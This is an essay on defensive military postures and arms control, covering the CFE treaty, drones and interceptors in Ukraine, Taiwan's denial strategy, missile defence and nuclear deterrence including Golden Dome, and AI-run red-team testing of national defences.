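The idea had more effect in Moscow. NATO and the Warsaw Pact had been negotiating over troop cuts in central Europe since 1973 without reaching a treaty. In 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev's government began to endorse defensive restructuring, and in 1987 the Warsaw Pact proposed talks on making both sides' non-nuclear strategies less offensive. *Going on the Defensive to Denuclearize Europe*, a Los Angeles Times commentary from that July, complained that the West had not answered. It pointed out that NATO had adopted its policy of possibly using nuclear weapons first because it thought its conventional forces were weaker than the Pact's.

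In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut 500,000 troops without waiting for an agreement. It would also withdraw 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with river-crossing assault units, which an invasion needs more than a defence does.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe followed on 19 November 1990. Its preamble, in the text that the OSCE publishes, commits the parties to eliminating "the capability for launching surprise attack and for initiating large-scale offensive action". The treaty set equal ceilings for the two blocs between the Atlantic and the Urals, which RFE/RL lists by type of weapon:

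| Weapon | Ceiling for each bloc | What it contributes to an invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | Breaking through and advancing under fire |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | Suppressing the defenders before and during an assault |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | Carrying infantry alongside the tanks |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | Surprise strikes and support for a moving army |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | Fast support beyond the reach of artillery |

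The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe allowed NATO and the Warsaw Pact to keep no more than 16,500 tanks each in active units, according to NTI, an American arms-control organisation. The treaty did not limit portable anti-tank missiles, mines or ground-based air-defence missiles. A government that wanted to spend more on its army could therefore still buy weapons suited to stopping an invasion.

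The ceilings also restricted where weapons could be based. They applied within nested zones spreading out from the centre of Europe (FAS), so a bloc could not gather its whole allowance at the front. Simonet (2025) explains that separate limits on the northern and southern flanks were meant to prevent new concentrations there and a possible encircling manoeuvre.

The parties carried out most of this. By 1995 they had destroyed 50,000 pieces of equipment, according to RFE/RL. *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*, an Arms Control Association guide, reports that they had conducted more than 4,000 on-site inspections by the time it was written.

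The treaty lasted longer than the division into blocs it was written for. In May 1992 the Soviet successor states divided the Soviet allowance among themselves at Tashkent. Russia stayed within its overall totals but exceeded its flank limits, even after the parties raised those limits in 1996. A revised treaty of 1999 would have replaced bloc ceilings with national and territorial ones. Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine ratified it, but NATO members declined to because Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023. NATO members suspended their participation in 2023 and 2024.

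### How much the treaty did by itself

Rival alliances can evidently agree on which equipment matters most for invasion, count it, destroy the surplus and admit each other's inspectors. They did all this with 1990 technology. But the same alliances had earlier talked for sixteen years without reaching an agreement, and they succeeded after Soviet policy changed. By the time they signed the treaty, communist governments had fallen across eastern Europe and Germany had reunited. The Warsaw Pact dissolved the following year.

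Under a companion agreement, each country set its own ceiling on military personnel in July 1992. According to FAS, in November 1995 the United States declared 107,166 troops in the area against a ceiling of 250,000, and Russia declared 818,471 against 1,450,000. Poland and Turkey were within 1 per cent of their limits. Most of the American and Russian cuts must have had causes other than the agreement, presumably the end of the Cold War and, in Russia's case, a collapsing economy.

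The treaty's bloc-wide parity made a surprise attack on NATO much harder, but it gave no comparable protection to a country between Russia and the alliance. After Tashkent, Russia was allowed about 6,400 tanks, roughly twice the number it had in active units when it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia could have invaded even if it had respected its overall ceiling.

The treaty is good evidence that limits on invasion forces can work once governments want them, but it gives little reason to expect that governments still preparing for war with each other will accept such limits.

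### Precisely constrained weapons

Drexler wants to constrain the weapons themselves. In *Coercive Cooperation*, an essay on how one power might press another towards mutual security, he writes that AI will enable "massive deployment of precisely constrained weapon systems" under verification. The essay does not specify the constraints. Range, fuel, location and software are the obvious candidates, and each has a different weakness.

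Mass production might help states defend their borders with shorter-range weapons. Suppose a state places launchers in a line 40 km behind its border and 60 km apart. To cover the whole border, each launcher needs a range of 50 km, because the point on the border midway between two launchers is √(40² + 30²) km from either. A launcher with that range can also hit targets up to 10 km inside the neighbour's territory. With three times as many launchers, 20 km apart, a range of about 41 km is enough, and the weapons reach only about 1 km past the border. A real defence would need more overlap, since an attacker could overwhelm the one or two launchers covering a given point. Still, a state that can afford many short-range weapons has less need for long-range ones, so its defence can look less like preparation for an attack.

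The owner can easily defeat the range limit by moving the launchers. If it drives them up to the border, weapons that reached 1 km across can now reach 41 km. Ukraine used a more extreme version of this tactic in June 2025, with small quadcopters that had a nominal range of a few kilometres. Its security service hid them in trucks, drove them across Russia and launched them at bomber bases, one of them more than 4,000 km from Ukraine.

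| Limit | How it might work | Cost to the defender | How the owner could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | A small motor, or an airframe with no room for a larger one | Attackers can bombard from outside its reach | Move the launcher forward, or carry the weapon to its target |
| Fuel | A small battery or tank, with few tanker vehicles for the force as a whole | Less time to search and less reserve in a long battle | Swap warhead weight for battery, or bring in civilian fuel trucks |
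| Location | Fixed mounts, or power and data cables that exist only on prepared sites | Fixed sites are easier to find and destroy | Build similar sites elsewhere, or add mobile generators and radio links |
| Software | The weapon refuses to arm outside set coordinates or against certain targets | An enemy may feed it a false position and switch it off | Load new software, or replace the control board |

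How long it takes to remove a limit on a weapon matters more than whether anyone can remove it. If a rival needs thirty days to notice a change and strengthen its defences, a software lock that the owner can remove overnight provides almost no protection on its own, while a lack of landing ships provides a lot because a fleet takes years to build. Engineers could make software limits slower to remove by burning them into the hardware, but a rival would still need a way to check this without learning how the weapon works. Drexler's order of events in *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* reflects this difficulty. He expects provably secure software to come first and the mass deployment of verifiably defensive systems to come last, because it depends on everything before it.

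Advanced production also weakens the physical limits, since building landing ships or larger motors may take months instead of years. *Coercive Cooperation* presents the continuity between offensive and defensive technology as an advantage because arms makers could convert what they built for competition to defence, but they could also convert it back. A limit would therefore be safest if it combined several obstacles, for example by pairing short-range weapons on fixed sites with an army that has few transport vehicles. A state that cheated would then have to change many things at once, some of them large enough to see from space.

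Limits on a weapon's range and power can loosen under the pressure of war. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, from the US Army War College, traces the development of Russia's Lancet, a drone that explodes on its target and is cheap enough to deploy in large numbers. Lancets examined up to early 2026 had more powerful warheads and better antennas for longer range. In January 2026, a Lancet in the Kharkiv region destroyed a German-made Gepard anti-aircraft gun, one of the systems meant to stop drones. Reconnaissance drones had supplied the coordinates.

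### Drones and interceptors in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best current evidence on whether cheap weapons can hold off an invader. Choussat (2026), writing in July, attributes 80 per cent of the war's casualties to drone strikes and notes that Russia has lost a third of its fleet to a country without a navy. Both suggest that drones can make movement in the open very dangerous, on land and at sea. This helps the defender, since an attacker has to move more. But drones have also made bombarding distant cities cheap, and a country may be able to stop an invasion without being able to protect its power stations.

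In air defence, the cost of an engagement can vary widely. Choussat reports that the United States has been spending millions of dollars to intercept Shahed drones over the Strait of Hormuz, though each Shahed costs a five-figure sum. If a $3 million missile stops a $30,000 drone, *R* is 0.01, counting only the price of the weapons. During 2025, Ukraine's forces began using interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. If an interceptor costs $3,000 and always hits, *R* is 10. If only one in three hits, the defender uses an average of three per Shahed stopped, at a cost of $9,000, and *R* is about 3.3.

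These illustrative sums favour the defender because they leave out radars, crews and the interceptors stationed at places nobody attacks. The attacker can also adapt. Russia has begun to fly a jet-powered version of the Shahed that propeller-driven interceptors struggle to catch. Even so, switching interceptors changed the ratio by a factor of several hundred in this example, against the same drone. An estimate of *R* from one air-defence system at one moment is therefore weak evidence of what a well-designed defence could achieve.

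Reported hit rates also vary widely. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an interview with the defence journalist Shashank Joshi and the former Pentagon official Mike Horowitz, puts the hit rate of Ukraine's low-cost precision systems above 80 per cent. Russia claimed 77.7 per cent for the Lancet by mid-2024. Choussat reports that 75 per cent of some types of drone never reach their targets, because jammers, guns, nets and interceptors stop them. The figures may cover different drones and leave out different failures, and armies have reason to exaggerate their successes. A $500 drone costs $625 per hit at a rate of 80 per cent and $2,000 at 25 per cent.

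Many of today's defences exploit weaknesses that better AI could remove, such as a drone's dependence on a radio link to its pilot. CWPS (2025), a blog on war and peace, argues that cheap autonomous drones will make attack dominant. It proposes a continuously updated index comparing the performance of attack and defence, and an international registry of highly autonomous systems. Such an index would be useful to Drexler's plan whatever it showed, if it measured invasion, bombardment and attacks at sea separately. They need separate measures because drones in Ukraine seem to help defenders on the ground but attackers from the air.

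### Denying an invasion of Taiwan

Taiwan is well suited to non-offensive defence. The strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, and an invading army would have to cross it in ships and aircraft that are hard to hide. Admiral Lee Hsi-ming, who headed Taiwan's general staff from 2017 to 2019, promoted a plan called the Overall Defence Concept. It gave priority to large numbers of small, mobile and fairly cheap weapons, including truck-launched anti-ship missiles, sea mines and portable air-defence missiles. Such weapons can sink a landing fleet but cannot put an army ashore in China. Strategists call this approach denial because it aims to make the invasion fail instead of punishing China afterwards.

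In *Security without Dystopia*, Drexler suggests that verification could support "a more defensive defense", and he cites *Defensive Defense*, a 2020 article in *The Washington Quarterly* on protecting US allies in Asia. If Taiwan, for example, could hold out longer by itself, the United States would have less need to plan early strikes on bases in mainland China. Such strikes are among the most dangerous steps in any war between nuclear powers.

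Denial has gaps, however. Anti-ship missiles on the coast would not by themselves end a blockade, and Taiwan imports nearly all its energy. Taiwan might also be unable to replace its weapons once fighting began, so it would have to build up large stocks beforehand. There is a political difficulty too, because Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory and objects to the island's permanent separation as well as to any military threat from it. A Taiwan that nobody could invade would not endanger China's cities, but it would frustrate one of the Chinese government's stated goals. Showing that the weapons are defensive could address Beijing's fear of attack, but it would not satisfy Beijing if it wants to keep the option of using force.

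### A shield at home and an army abroad

Even a purely defensive system can help an aggressor. After sending troops back into the Rhineland in 1936, Germany built a line of fortifications facing France. In September 1939 it left a relatively weak force there and sent most of its army into Poland. The bunkers could not move and were defensive by any of the tests above, but they made the invasion of Poland less risky by reducing the force Germany needed to keep in the west.

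The same could happen with automated defences. Suppose a state needs 60 of its 100 units of military strength to guard its borders, and better technology cuts this to 30. The state now has 70 units free for other uses instead of 40. Its main rival may be safe behind automated defences of its own, while a smaller country without them faces a greater threat than before. Two great powers could therefore satisfy both of Møller's inequalities and still leave other countries exposed.

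Drexler's *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* proposes verified limits on offensive forces. These limits would protect a smaller country if they applied to a state's total ability to invade. If each great power's forces were capped only at what the other could withstand, the smaller country would need either its own defensive shield or a lower cap on both great powers.

A lower cap has a drawback, because liberating a country takes the same kinds of forces as invading one. Once an aggressor has taken ground and dug in, it gains many of the defender's advantages, and driving it out requires an attack. Ukraine faced this problem in 2023, when its counteroffensive in the south failed to break through Russian minefields and trenches. A strict cap would also forbid the long-range transport that allies need to help a distant victim.

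Møller's solution was to divide such forces among several countries. One might supply aircraft carriers and another the logistics, so that together they could liberate an occupied country but none could mount a large invasion alone. This would suit medium-sized allies better than the United States, which already has all the parts and would have to give some up. It would also give each essential contributor a veto over any rescue, so a small country would have to judge whether they would all agree in time.

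## Missile defence and nuclear deterrence

A state that cannot invade its rival may still be able to destroy the rival's cities within half an hour. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because a state can use them on an enemy's population without first defeating its army. James Fearon illustrates this with North Korea in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, and before 1945 such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Its nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion, even though the United States has thousands more.

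Fearon compares older great-power wars to wrestling matches, where strength and skill decide the winner. A crisis between two states with second-strike capability is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one. So conquering a nuclear power becomes very unlikely, but the risk of nuclear war remains wherever both sides care intensely about the same thing.

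The record fits this account so far. The Soviet Union and China fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in 1999 and 2025, but no nuclear power has tried to conquer another. There are few cases, and nobody knows how much luck contributed.

Mutual vulnerability may also have helped rivals cooperate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. If they are right, a government that expects to escape this vulnerability has one less reason to negotiate.

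### How a shield can threaten retaliation

Suppose state A has 400 warheads, and its rival B has a missile shield that can engage 100 of them with 80 per cent success. If A attacks first, the shield stops 80 warheads and 320 land. But if B strikes first and destroys 90 per cent of A's warheads, A has 40 left. If A retaliates with those, the shield can engage all of them, and 8 land.

Without the shield, 400 warheads would land if B were the victim of an unprovoked attack, and 40 if B started the war. The shield reduces the first number by a fifth and the second by four fifths.

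With the shield, striking first reduces the number of warheads that land on B by 312, slightly less than the reduction of 360 without it. The shield is still dangerous because damage doesn't rise in proportion to the number of warheads. Once 100 have hit B's largest cities, the next 220 would add much less damage, whereas the difference between 40 and 8 might decide whether B survives as a country. A leader who thought war was coming anyway might strike first in the hope that only 8 would land.

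A will want to restore its retaliation to 40 warheads on target. Since the shield can stop 80, A needs 120 to survive a first strike, and it has three main ways to get them:

- It can triple its arsenal to 1,200, of which 10 per cent would survive. An unprovoked attack would then land 1,120 warheads on B, nearly three times as many as before B built the shield.
- It can hide or protect its weapons better, so that 30 per cent of the original 400 survive. This makes both sides safer.
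- It can plan to fire as soon as its sensors detect an attack, before B's missiles arrive. A false alarm could then start the war.

B may have built its shield only to stop an accidental launch or an attack by a smaller enemy. But A can't rely on this, because the same interceptors would work against whatever remained of A's force.

How much A should worry depends on how many of its weapons would survive an attack by B. If B could destroy only 30 per cent of them, 280 would remain and 200 would land despite the shield. Interceptors that guard missile silos can strengthen deterrence. If A used them to cut the share of its warheads that B could destroy from 90 to 70 per cent, it would have its 120 surviving warheads without building more.

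### From the 1972 treaty to the American withdrawal

If this reasoning is right, missile defences should lead rival states to build nuclear forces that are larger or harder to intercept, and limits on those defences should make nuclear arms cuts easier. History supports the first prediction fairly well and the second only partly.

The Soviet Union began building interceptors around Moscow in the 1960s. Partly in response, the United States fitted several warheads to each missile. Britain spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, a system of decoys and hardened warheads intended to ensure its few submarines could still hit Moscow. When the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed limits on missile defences in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that defence was moral and attack was immoral, but Soviet leaders accepted McNamara's argument within five years.

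The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site each. The treaty also banned mobile, sea-based, air-based and space-based systems. The single American site protected missile silos in North Dakota and closed in 1976, within months of becoming operational. A parallel agreement froze the number of missile launchers, but both sides still had reasons to build more weapons besides overcoming missile defences. They kept adding warheads to their missiles, and their arsenals grew for more than a decade.

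In March 1983 Ronald Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on defences that he hoped would make nuclear weapons obsolete. He conceded in the same speech that a state with both shields and offensive weapons could look as if it were preparing for aggression. In February 1985 his arms-control adviser, Paul Nitze, set two criteria that any new defence should meet in addition to working:

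1. **Survivability.** The defence must be able to withstand attack. Otherwise it becomes a tempting first target, and its owner may feel pressure to use its own missiles before losing the shield.
2. **Cost-effectiveness at the margin.** Adding defence must cost less than adding the weapons needed to overcome it. Otherwise the rival can always afford to build more.

In the notation used earlier, Nitze's cost criterion requires *R* to be above 1 for each additional missile. The Strategic Defense Initiative never met this standard. The United States ended the program in 1993 after spending about $30 billion and deploying no space-based interceptors.

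Nobody knew how to build Reagan's proposed missile shield, but it still helped to block an arms agreement. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed halving their strategic weapons within five years and abolishing ballistic missiles, or even all nuclear weapons, within ten. Gorbachev wanted the United States to confine its work on space defences to the laboratory for those ten years. Reagan refused and offered to share the finished shield. Gorbachev did not believe him, saying that the Americans would not even share dairy equipment. The summit ended without a deal.

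The dispute continued through the negotiations on the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). According to Congressional Research Service (2025), Soviet leaders tried to keep the United States in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and to limit space-based defences. They signed START in 1991 without new limits on missile defences, but warned that they might withdraw from it if the United States abandoned the ABM Treaty.

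The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, citing missile threats from smaller states. Russia then said it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Yet the two countries had agreed to further cuts three weeks earlier, and their deployed arsenals continued to shrink for years.

One explanation is that the new American system was small. By the end of 2017 it had 44 long-range interceptors, too few to stop much of a Russian retaliatory strike. But Russia also prepared for a larger system. Fearon thinks the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty and concern about American missile defence contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would reach a coastal city under water. The prospect of large defences has evidently been more disruptive than small existing ones, which have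 coexisted with large cuts in nuclear arsenals. This is presumably because new submarines and missiles take so long to develop that planners must respond to defences a rival might have in twenty years.

### Golden Dome in late 2026

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a shield against every kind of missile attack on the United States, including attacks by Russia and China. The resulting programme, Golden Dome, has begun with a smaller goal. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, described two stages, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*. The first, due by 2028, would mostly connect systems the military already has, to deter a strike on America's leaders or a limited attack by a rogue state. The second, due in 2035, would add technology that isn't ready yet, such as directed-energy weapons.

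Guetlein puts the cost at about $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty years, in 2026 dollars. The two figures cover different periods and probably different systems. The Pentagon has not published a full design, so the budget office priced a hypothetical one that would broadly meet the president's order. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* lists its four layers:

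| Layer | Size | Intended targets |
|---|---|---|
| Space-based interceptors | 7,800 satellites | Up to 10 intercontinental missiles launched almost together, and hypersonic gliders |
| Upper surface layer | 3 sites with 60 interceptors each | Intercontinental missiles |
| Lower surface layer | 4 sites with 48 interceptors each | Intercontinental missiles and hypersonic gliders |
| Regional layer | 35 sites | Intercontinental missiles, gliders and cruise missiles |

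The space layer accounts for $743 billion of the total, or about $74 billion for each of the ten missiles. Even if each missile cost the attacker $500 million, a high estimate, *R* would be about 0.007. This figure uses the average cost of stopping a missile, while Nitze's criterion concerns the cost of stopping one more. The two costs are probably similar, because only a few of the orbiting satellites are close enough to a launch site at any moment. Doubling the number of missiles launched together from one area would therefore require roughly twice as many satellites.

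*There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an American Physical Society finding that stopping one modern solid-fuel missile could take at least 1,600 space-based interceptors. That is more than twice the 780 satellites per missile in the budget office's design.

It is also doubtful that a satellite-based defence would survive an attack. To open a gap, an attacker needs to destroy only the satellites that would be close enough to intercept its missiles at launch. American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites.

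Even limited attacks could exceed the capacity of the space layer. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* estimates that a coercive strike by Russia or China might involve a dozen missiles with 60 warheads, and that a single Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles with about 100 warheads. North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 missiles. The surface layers would have to intercept any missiles or warheads that got past the satellites. The budget office expects a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack to overwhelm the whole system.

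Development is far from complete. The Space Force has awarded twelve companies contracts worth up to $3.2 billion to develop space-based interceptors. At the end of November 2026, CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports* said that five companies had been cut from parts of the competition after performing poorly at the first milestone. SpaceX was cut from the software contest but remains in the hardware contest.

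Funding is also uncertain. Senate appropriators cut the 2027 request from $17.5 billion to $9.4 billion, according to *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations*, a Cato Institute article that opposes the programme. Democrats, who have questioned its cost and purpose, will take control of Congress in January. Guetlein will not pursue the space interceptors if their cost is unacceptable, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Romanian newspaper Adevărul in *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*.

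Russia and China are responding to what Golden Dome might become. Fakti.bg's *Missile race! Russia and Belarus reject weapons in space* reports that the two countries named Golden Dome in a joint statement to the United Nations and called for a binding agreement to prevent an arms race in space. CSIS's *Golden Dome for America* quotes two Chinese scholars who call the project a "fundamental break" from earlier American policy because it aims to stop strategic strikes by great powers as well as small attacks. China has reason to look beyond the modest first stage. It has far fewer warheads than Russia, so a shield that could not stop an unprovoked Chinese attack might still stop many of the warheads China had left to launch after an American first strike.

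No treaty now limits the largest nuclear arsenals. New START, the last such treaty between the United States and Russia, expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had said that Russia could keep to its limits if the United States did the same (Congressional Research Service, 2026). China says it won't discuss limits until the United States and Russia reduce their stockpiles, according to *Golden Dome and a New Kind of Nuclear Arms Race* in Georgetown Security Studies Review.

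In November 2026 the leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and agreed to start a dialogue on nuclear risks. But their declaration set no timetable for binding talks on cuts, according to the Egyptian outlet Sada El-Balad in *اتفاق ثلاثي بين أمريكا وروسيا والصين لخفض المخاطر النووية وزيادة إمدادات النفط* (2026).

### Whether AI could find the hidden weapons

An attacker's missile defences threaten the other side's ability to retaliate most when few of that side's weapons survive a first strike. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles survive mainly by hiding, so better ways to find them could affect deterrence more than better interceptors.

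A missile launcher on a truck is hard to hit because it can move while the warhead is in flight. If the truck travels at 50 km/h and the warhead takes thirty minutes to arrive, the truck could be anywhere within 25 km of where the attacker last saw it, an area of nearly 2,000 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys trucks within 3 km, the attacker needs about 70 to cover that area, though fewer if the truck must stay on roads. AI could help the attacker follow the truck continuously by combining images from many satellites and drones. If the attacker could also steer its warhead in flight, one or two might be enough.

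Submarines are hard to track because radio waves and light don't travel far through seawater. AI might pick out faint sounds from ocean noise, or combine them with small magnetic disturbances and traces of a submarine's wake. The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026) describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress. The last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol, but detection technology would already be fifty years ahead of what planners had expected by the time that submarine retired. This is a thought experiment, and a century of research might still fail to make a quiet submarine detectable. But it shows how a weapon designed to last for decades could become vulnerable before its owner could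 replace it.

Fearon nevertheless thinks second-strike capabilities would survive. A disarming attack would have to find submarines, trucks, aircraft and hidden stores, and destroy them all at nearly the same time. If a state had 50 mobile launchers and an attacker had an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all would be about 8 per cent. With a 99 per cent chance for each, it would be about 60 per cent.

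The attacker also couldn't know these percentages with much confidence. A government can test a missile or a sensor but can't rehearse the entire attack, so even very capable AI would have to estimate the attack's chances of success from simulations. The defender can make the problem harder by using decoys or by moving its forces at random, since even a very intelligent attacker can't predict random movements without information about them.

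A cyberattack on the systems that control nuclear weapons might let an attacker neutralise the weapons without finding them. Fearon proposes isolating those systems more rigorously from outside networks. He adds that disabling communications would probably work only temporarily, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

Fearon is even more doubtful about a perfect shield. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and many incoming objects may be decoys. States can also attack without missiles, by smuggling small bombs into a rival's territory or releasing underwater drones near its ports. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, a suggestion Fearon credits to Andrew Lim.

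*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposing view that the first state to develop superintelligence could overpower everyone else. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects the resulting military lead to be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents". He suggests that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

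Aschenbrenner's suggestion addresses the cost problem. At the budget office's price of $22 million per satellite, 1,600 interceptors would cost about $35 billion. To match the price of a $500 million missile, they would have to become about seventy times cheaper. Automated factories might achieve this, but they would also make a rival's missiles and decoys cheaper, so the defender's advantage would last only if attacking forces were capped.

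Fearon seems right that neither a perfect first strike nor a perfect shield is likely against a large, well-hidden force. But he treats them as alternatives, and the example of 400 warheads shows that two imperfect systems can be dangerous together. A strike that destroys 90 per cent of an arsenal and a shield that stops 80 per cent of the rest eliminate 98 per cent between them. The attacker would still be taking an enormous risk, because a single Russian submarine that survived the strike could launch about 100 warheads, and the example shield would let 20 through.

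Leaders may also act on false beliefs about AI. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what decision-makers believe the technology can do, whether or not those beliefs are correct. Fearon thinks a planned attack is less likely than one that begins in a crisis, when each side fears that the other is about to strike. Steps to preserve the ability to retaliate may also create new dangers. Bombs hidden near a rival's ports would be very hard to count or control, and terrorists might steal them.

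### Cutting warheads first or building shields first

A transition to defence could begin with either cutting warheads or building shields. Suppose A and B each have 400 warheads and want to cut to 100 and each have a shield like the one in the example. They agree to keep only single-warhead missiles, with each launcher in a separate place. Once both are down to 100, an attacker that fires two missiles at each launcher would use its whole arsenal to hit at most 50 of its rival's missiles.

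| Stage | Warheads that land in an unprovoked attack | Warheads that land in retaliation after a first strike |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: 400 each, no shields | 400 | 40 |
| Shields first: 400 each, with shields | 320 | 8 |
| Cuts first: 100 each, no shields | 100 | at least 50 |
| Final stage: 100 each, with shields | 20 | at least 10 |

The two states reach the same final stage whether they build shields or cut their arsenals first, but building shields first takes them through the most dangerous combination, in which both have shields and uncut arsenals. Each would then face 320 warheads if it waited for the other to attack, but only 8 if it struck first. If they cut their arsenals first, striking first reduces the number of warheads the attacker faces from 100 to 50 at best and leaves it without any missiles.

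The cuts have to remove the warheads most exposed to a first strike. If the remaining 100 were as exposed as the original 400, only 10 would survive a strike, fewer than before the cuts.

Hidden weapons are the main problem with cutting arsenals first. After deep cuts, a state that had secretly kept 100 extra warheads could fire two at every enemy launcher. Missile defences become useful at this stage because they reduce what a cheating state can achieve. Reagan made a similar argument at Reykjavik when he compared his proposed missile defence to the gas masks that countries kept after banning poison gas. Deep cuts would also have to include China before long, since the United States and Russia would not want arsenals much smaller than China's.

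Nitze proposed about ten years of deep cuts to nuclear arsenals, followed by a gradual transition to defences and finally the elimination of nuclear weapons. He warned that the transition must avoid any mix of weapons and defences that would give either side a reason to strike first in a crisis.

Drexler's plan is less clear about the order, but his suggestion that massive defensive deployment could neutralise existing arsenals implies building shields while the missiles are still there. Deploying in step would stop one side from becoming invulnerable before the other. But both sides would still be equally tempted to strike in the table's most dangerous stage, where their shields are equal.

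Very fast production might shorten that stage. If each shield could engage all 400 warheads with 99 per cent success, only 4 would land in an unprovoked attack, and striking first would gain little. But a rival would probably anticipate such a shield. Nobody could test it against a real nuclear attack, and it would not stop a bomb delivered in a shipping container.

As it stands, Drexler's proposal does not solve the nuclear problem. It contains much of what a solution would need, including limits on offensive weapons and preparation before the late pivot, but it lacks a sequence that preserves states' ability to retaliate until the end. States could first make their own nuclear forces harder to destroy, then cut the weapons best suited to a first strike, and only then build large shields for their cities. Submarines would be among the last weapons cut. If the United States builds Golden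 Dome as the president ordered, it would reverse this sequence, building a national shield while no treaty limits the missiles the shield is meant to stop.

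## Testing defences with AI red teams

A government cannot rehearse an all-out attack on its own country, so it has to trust most of its defences before an enemy has tried them. To justify that trust, Drexler proposed a contest between red and blue teams, the first of the four steps he set out in 2019. Engineers already run small versions, such as automated searches for software bugs and mock orders designed to get past screening at DNA-synthesis firms. Drexler wants AI to run such contests on the defences of whole countries.

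### Attack, repair, repeat

Suppose a blue team proposes radars, guns and interceptors to protect a stretch of border from drones. The red team gets the complete design and searches for attacks that would succeed, such as flying too low for the radar to detect or sending decoys until the interceptors run out. The blue team fixes those weaknesses, and the red team searches again on the new design. When the red team finds very little more, the state builds the system, with a margin for attacks the red team missed.

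How fast a design improves depends on how well its flaws are repaired as well as how many are found. Suppose a design starts with 100 flaws, the red team finds 40 per cent of the remaining flaws in each round, and every ten repairs create one new flaw. About 11 flaws remain after five rounds and about one after ten. If every two repairs create a new flaw, about 11 remain even after ten rounds. The share found would usually fall over time, because the flaws that survive the early rounds tend to be harder to find.

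Stopping tests early can be dangerous, since an attacker needs only one flaw. If 20 flaws remain and an attacker has an independent 5 per cent chance of finding each, the chance of finding at least one is about 64 per cent. AI could help most by making extra rounds of testing quick. A large military exercise can take two years to prepare, while a simulated attack can run thousands of times overnight.

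Drexler says a thorough search for possible weapons would need a good approximation to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls technological completion, roughly the point at which people have developed every important technology that is possible. His approach needs only the designs, because a red team can simulate a weapon that nobody has built. But nobody could show that a list of possible weapons was complete, so the defence also needs protection against weapons the red team has missed.

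### Two safeguards

Drexler proposes that the simulations should err in the attacker's favour about what weapons can do, and that the defender should have far more of everything than the attacker.

If 100 drones attack and trials suggest that an interceptor hits its target 80 per cent of the time, three interceptors per drone would let fewer than one drone through on average. A simulation biased towards the attacker might use a hit rate of only 50 per cent, and the defender would then need seven interceptors per drone to do as well.

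| True chance that an interceptor hits | Drones that get through with three interceptors each | Drones that get through with seven each |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.001 |
| 60% | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 12.5 | 0.8 |
| 40% | 21.6 | 2.8 |

A state that plans on its best estimate of the hit rate will have too few interceptors if that estimate was optimistic. If it plans on 50 per cent instead, it can be wrong by a fair amount and still stop nearly everything, but it needs 700 interceptors rather than 300. Planning on 20 per cent would require 2,100. Drexler asks for margins that are ample without being excessively conservative, which is sensible, but someone still has to choose the number, and officials who want the system to pass will prefer a different one from officials who want to cancel it.

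Giving the defender more resources than the attacker is harder between states than in the 2019 scenario, where defenders could prepare before any serious opponent acted. A rival with as much industry as the defender can double its attack. At a hit rate of one half, the 700 interceptors would let about 19 of 200 drones through. Negotiators can therefore also use the test result as a term of an agreement, since this design works if the rival has no more than one drone for every seven interceptors.

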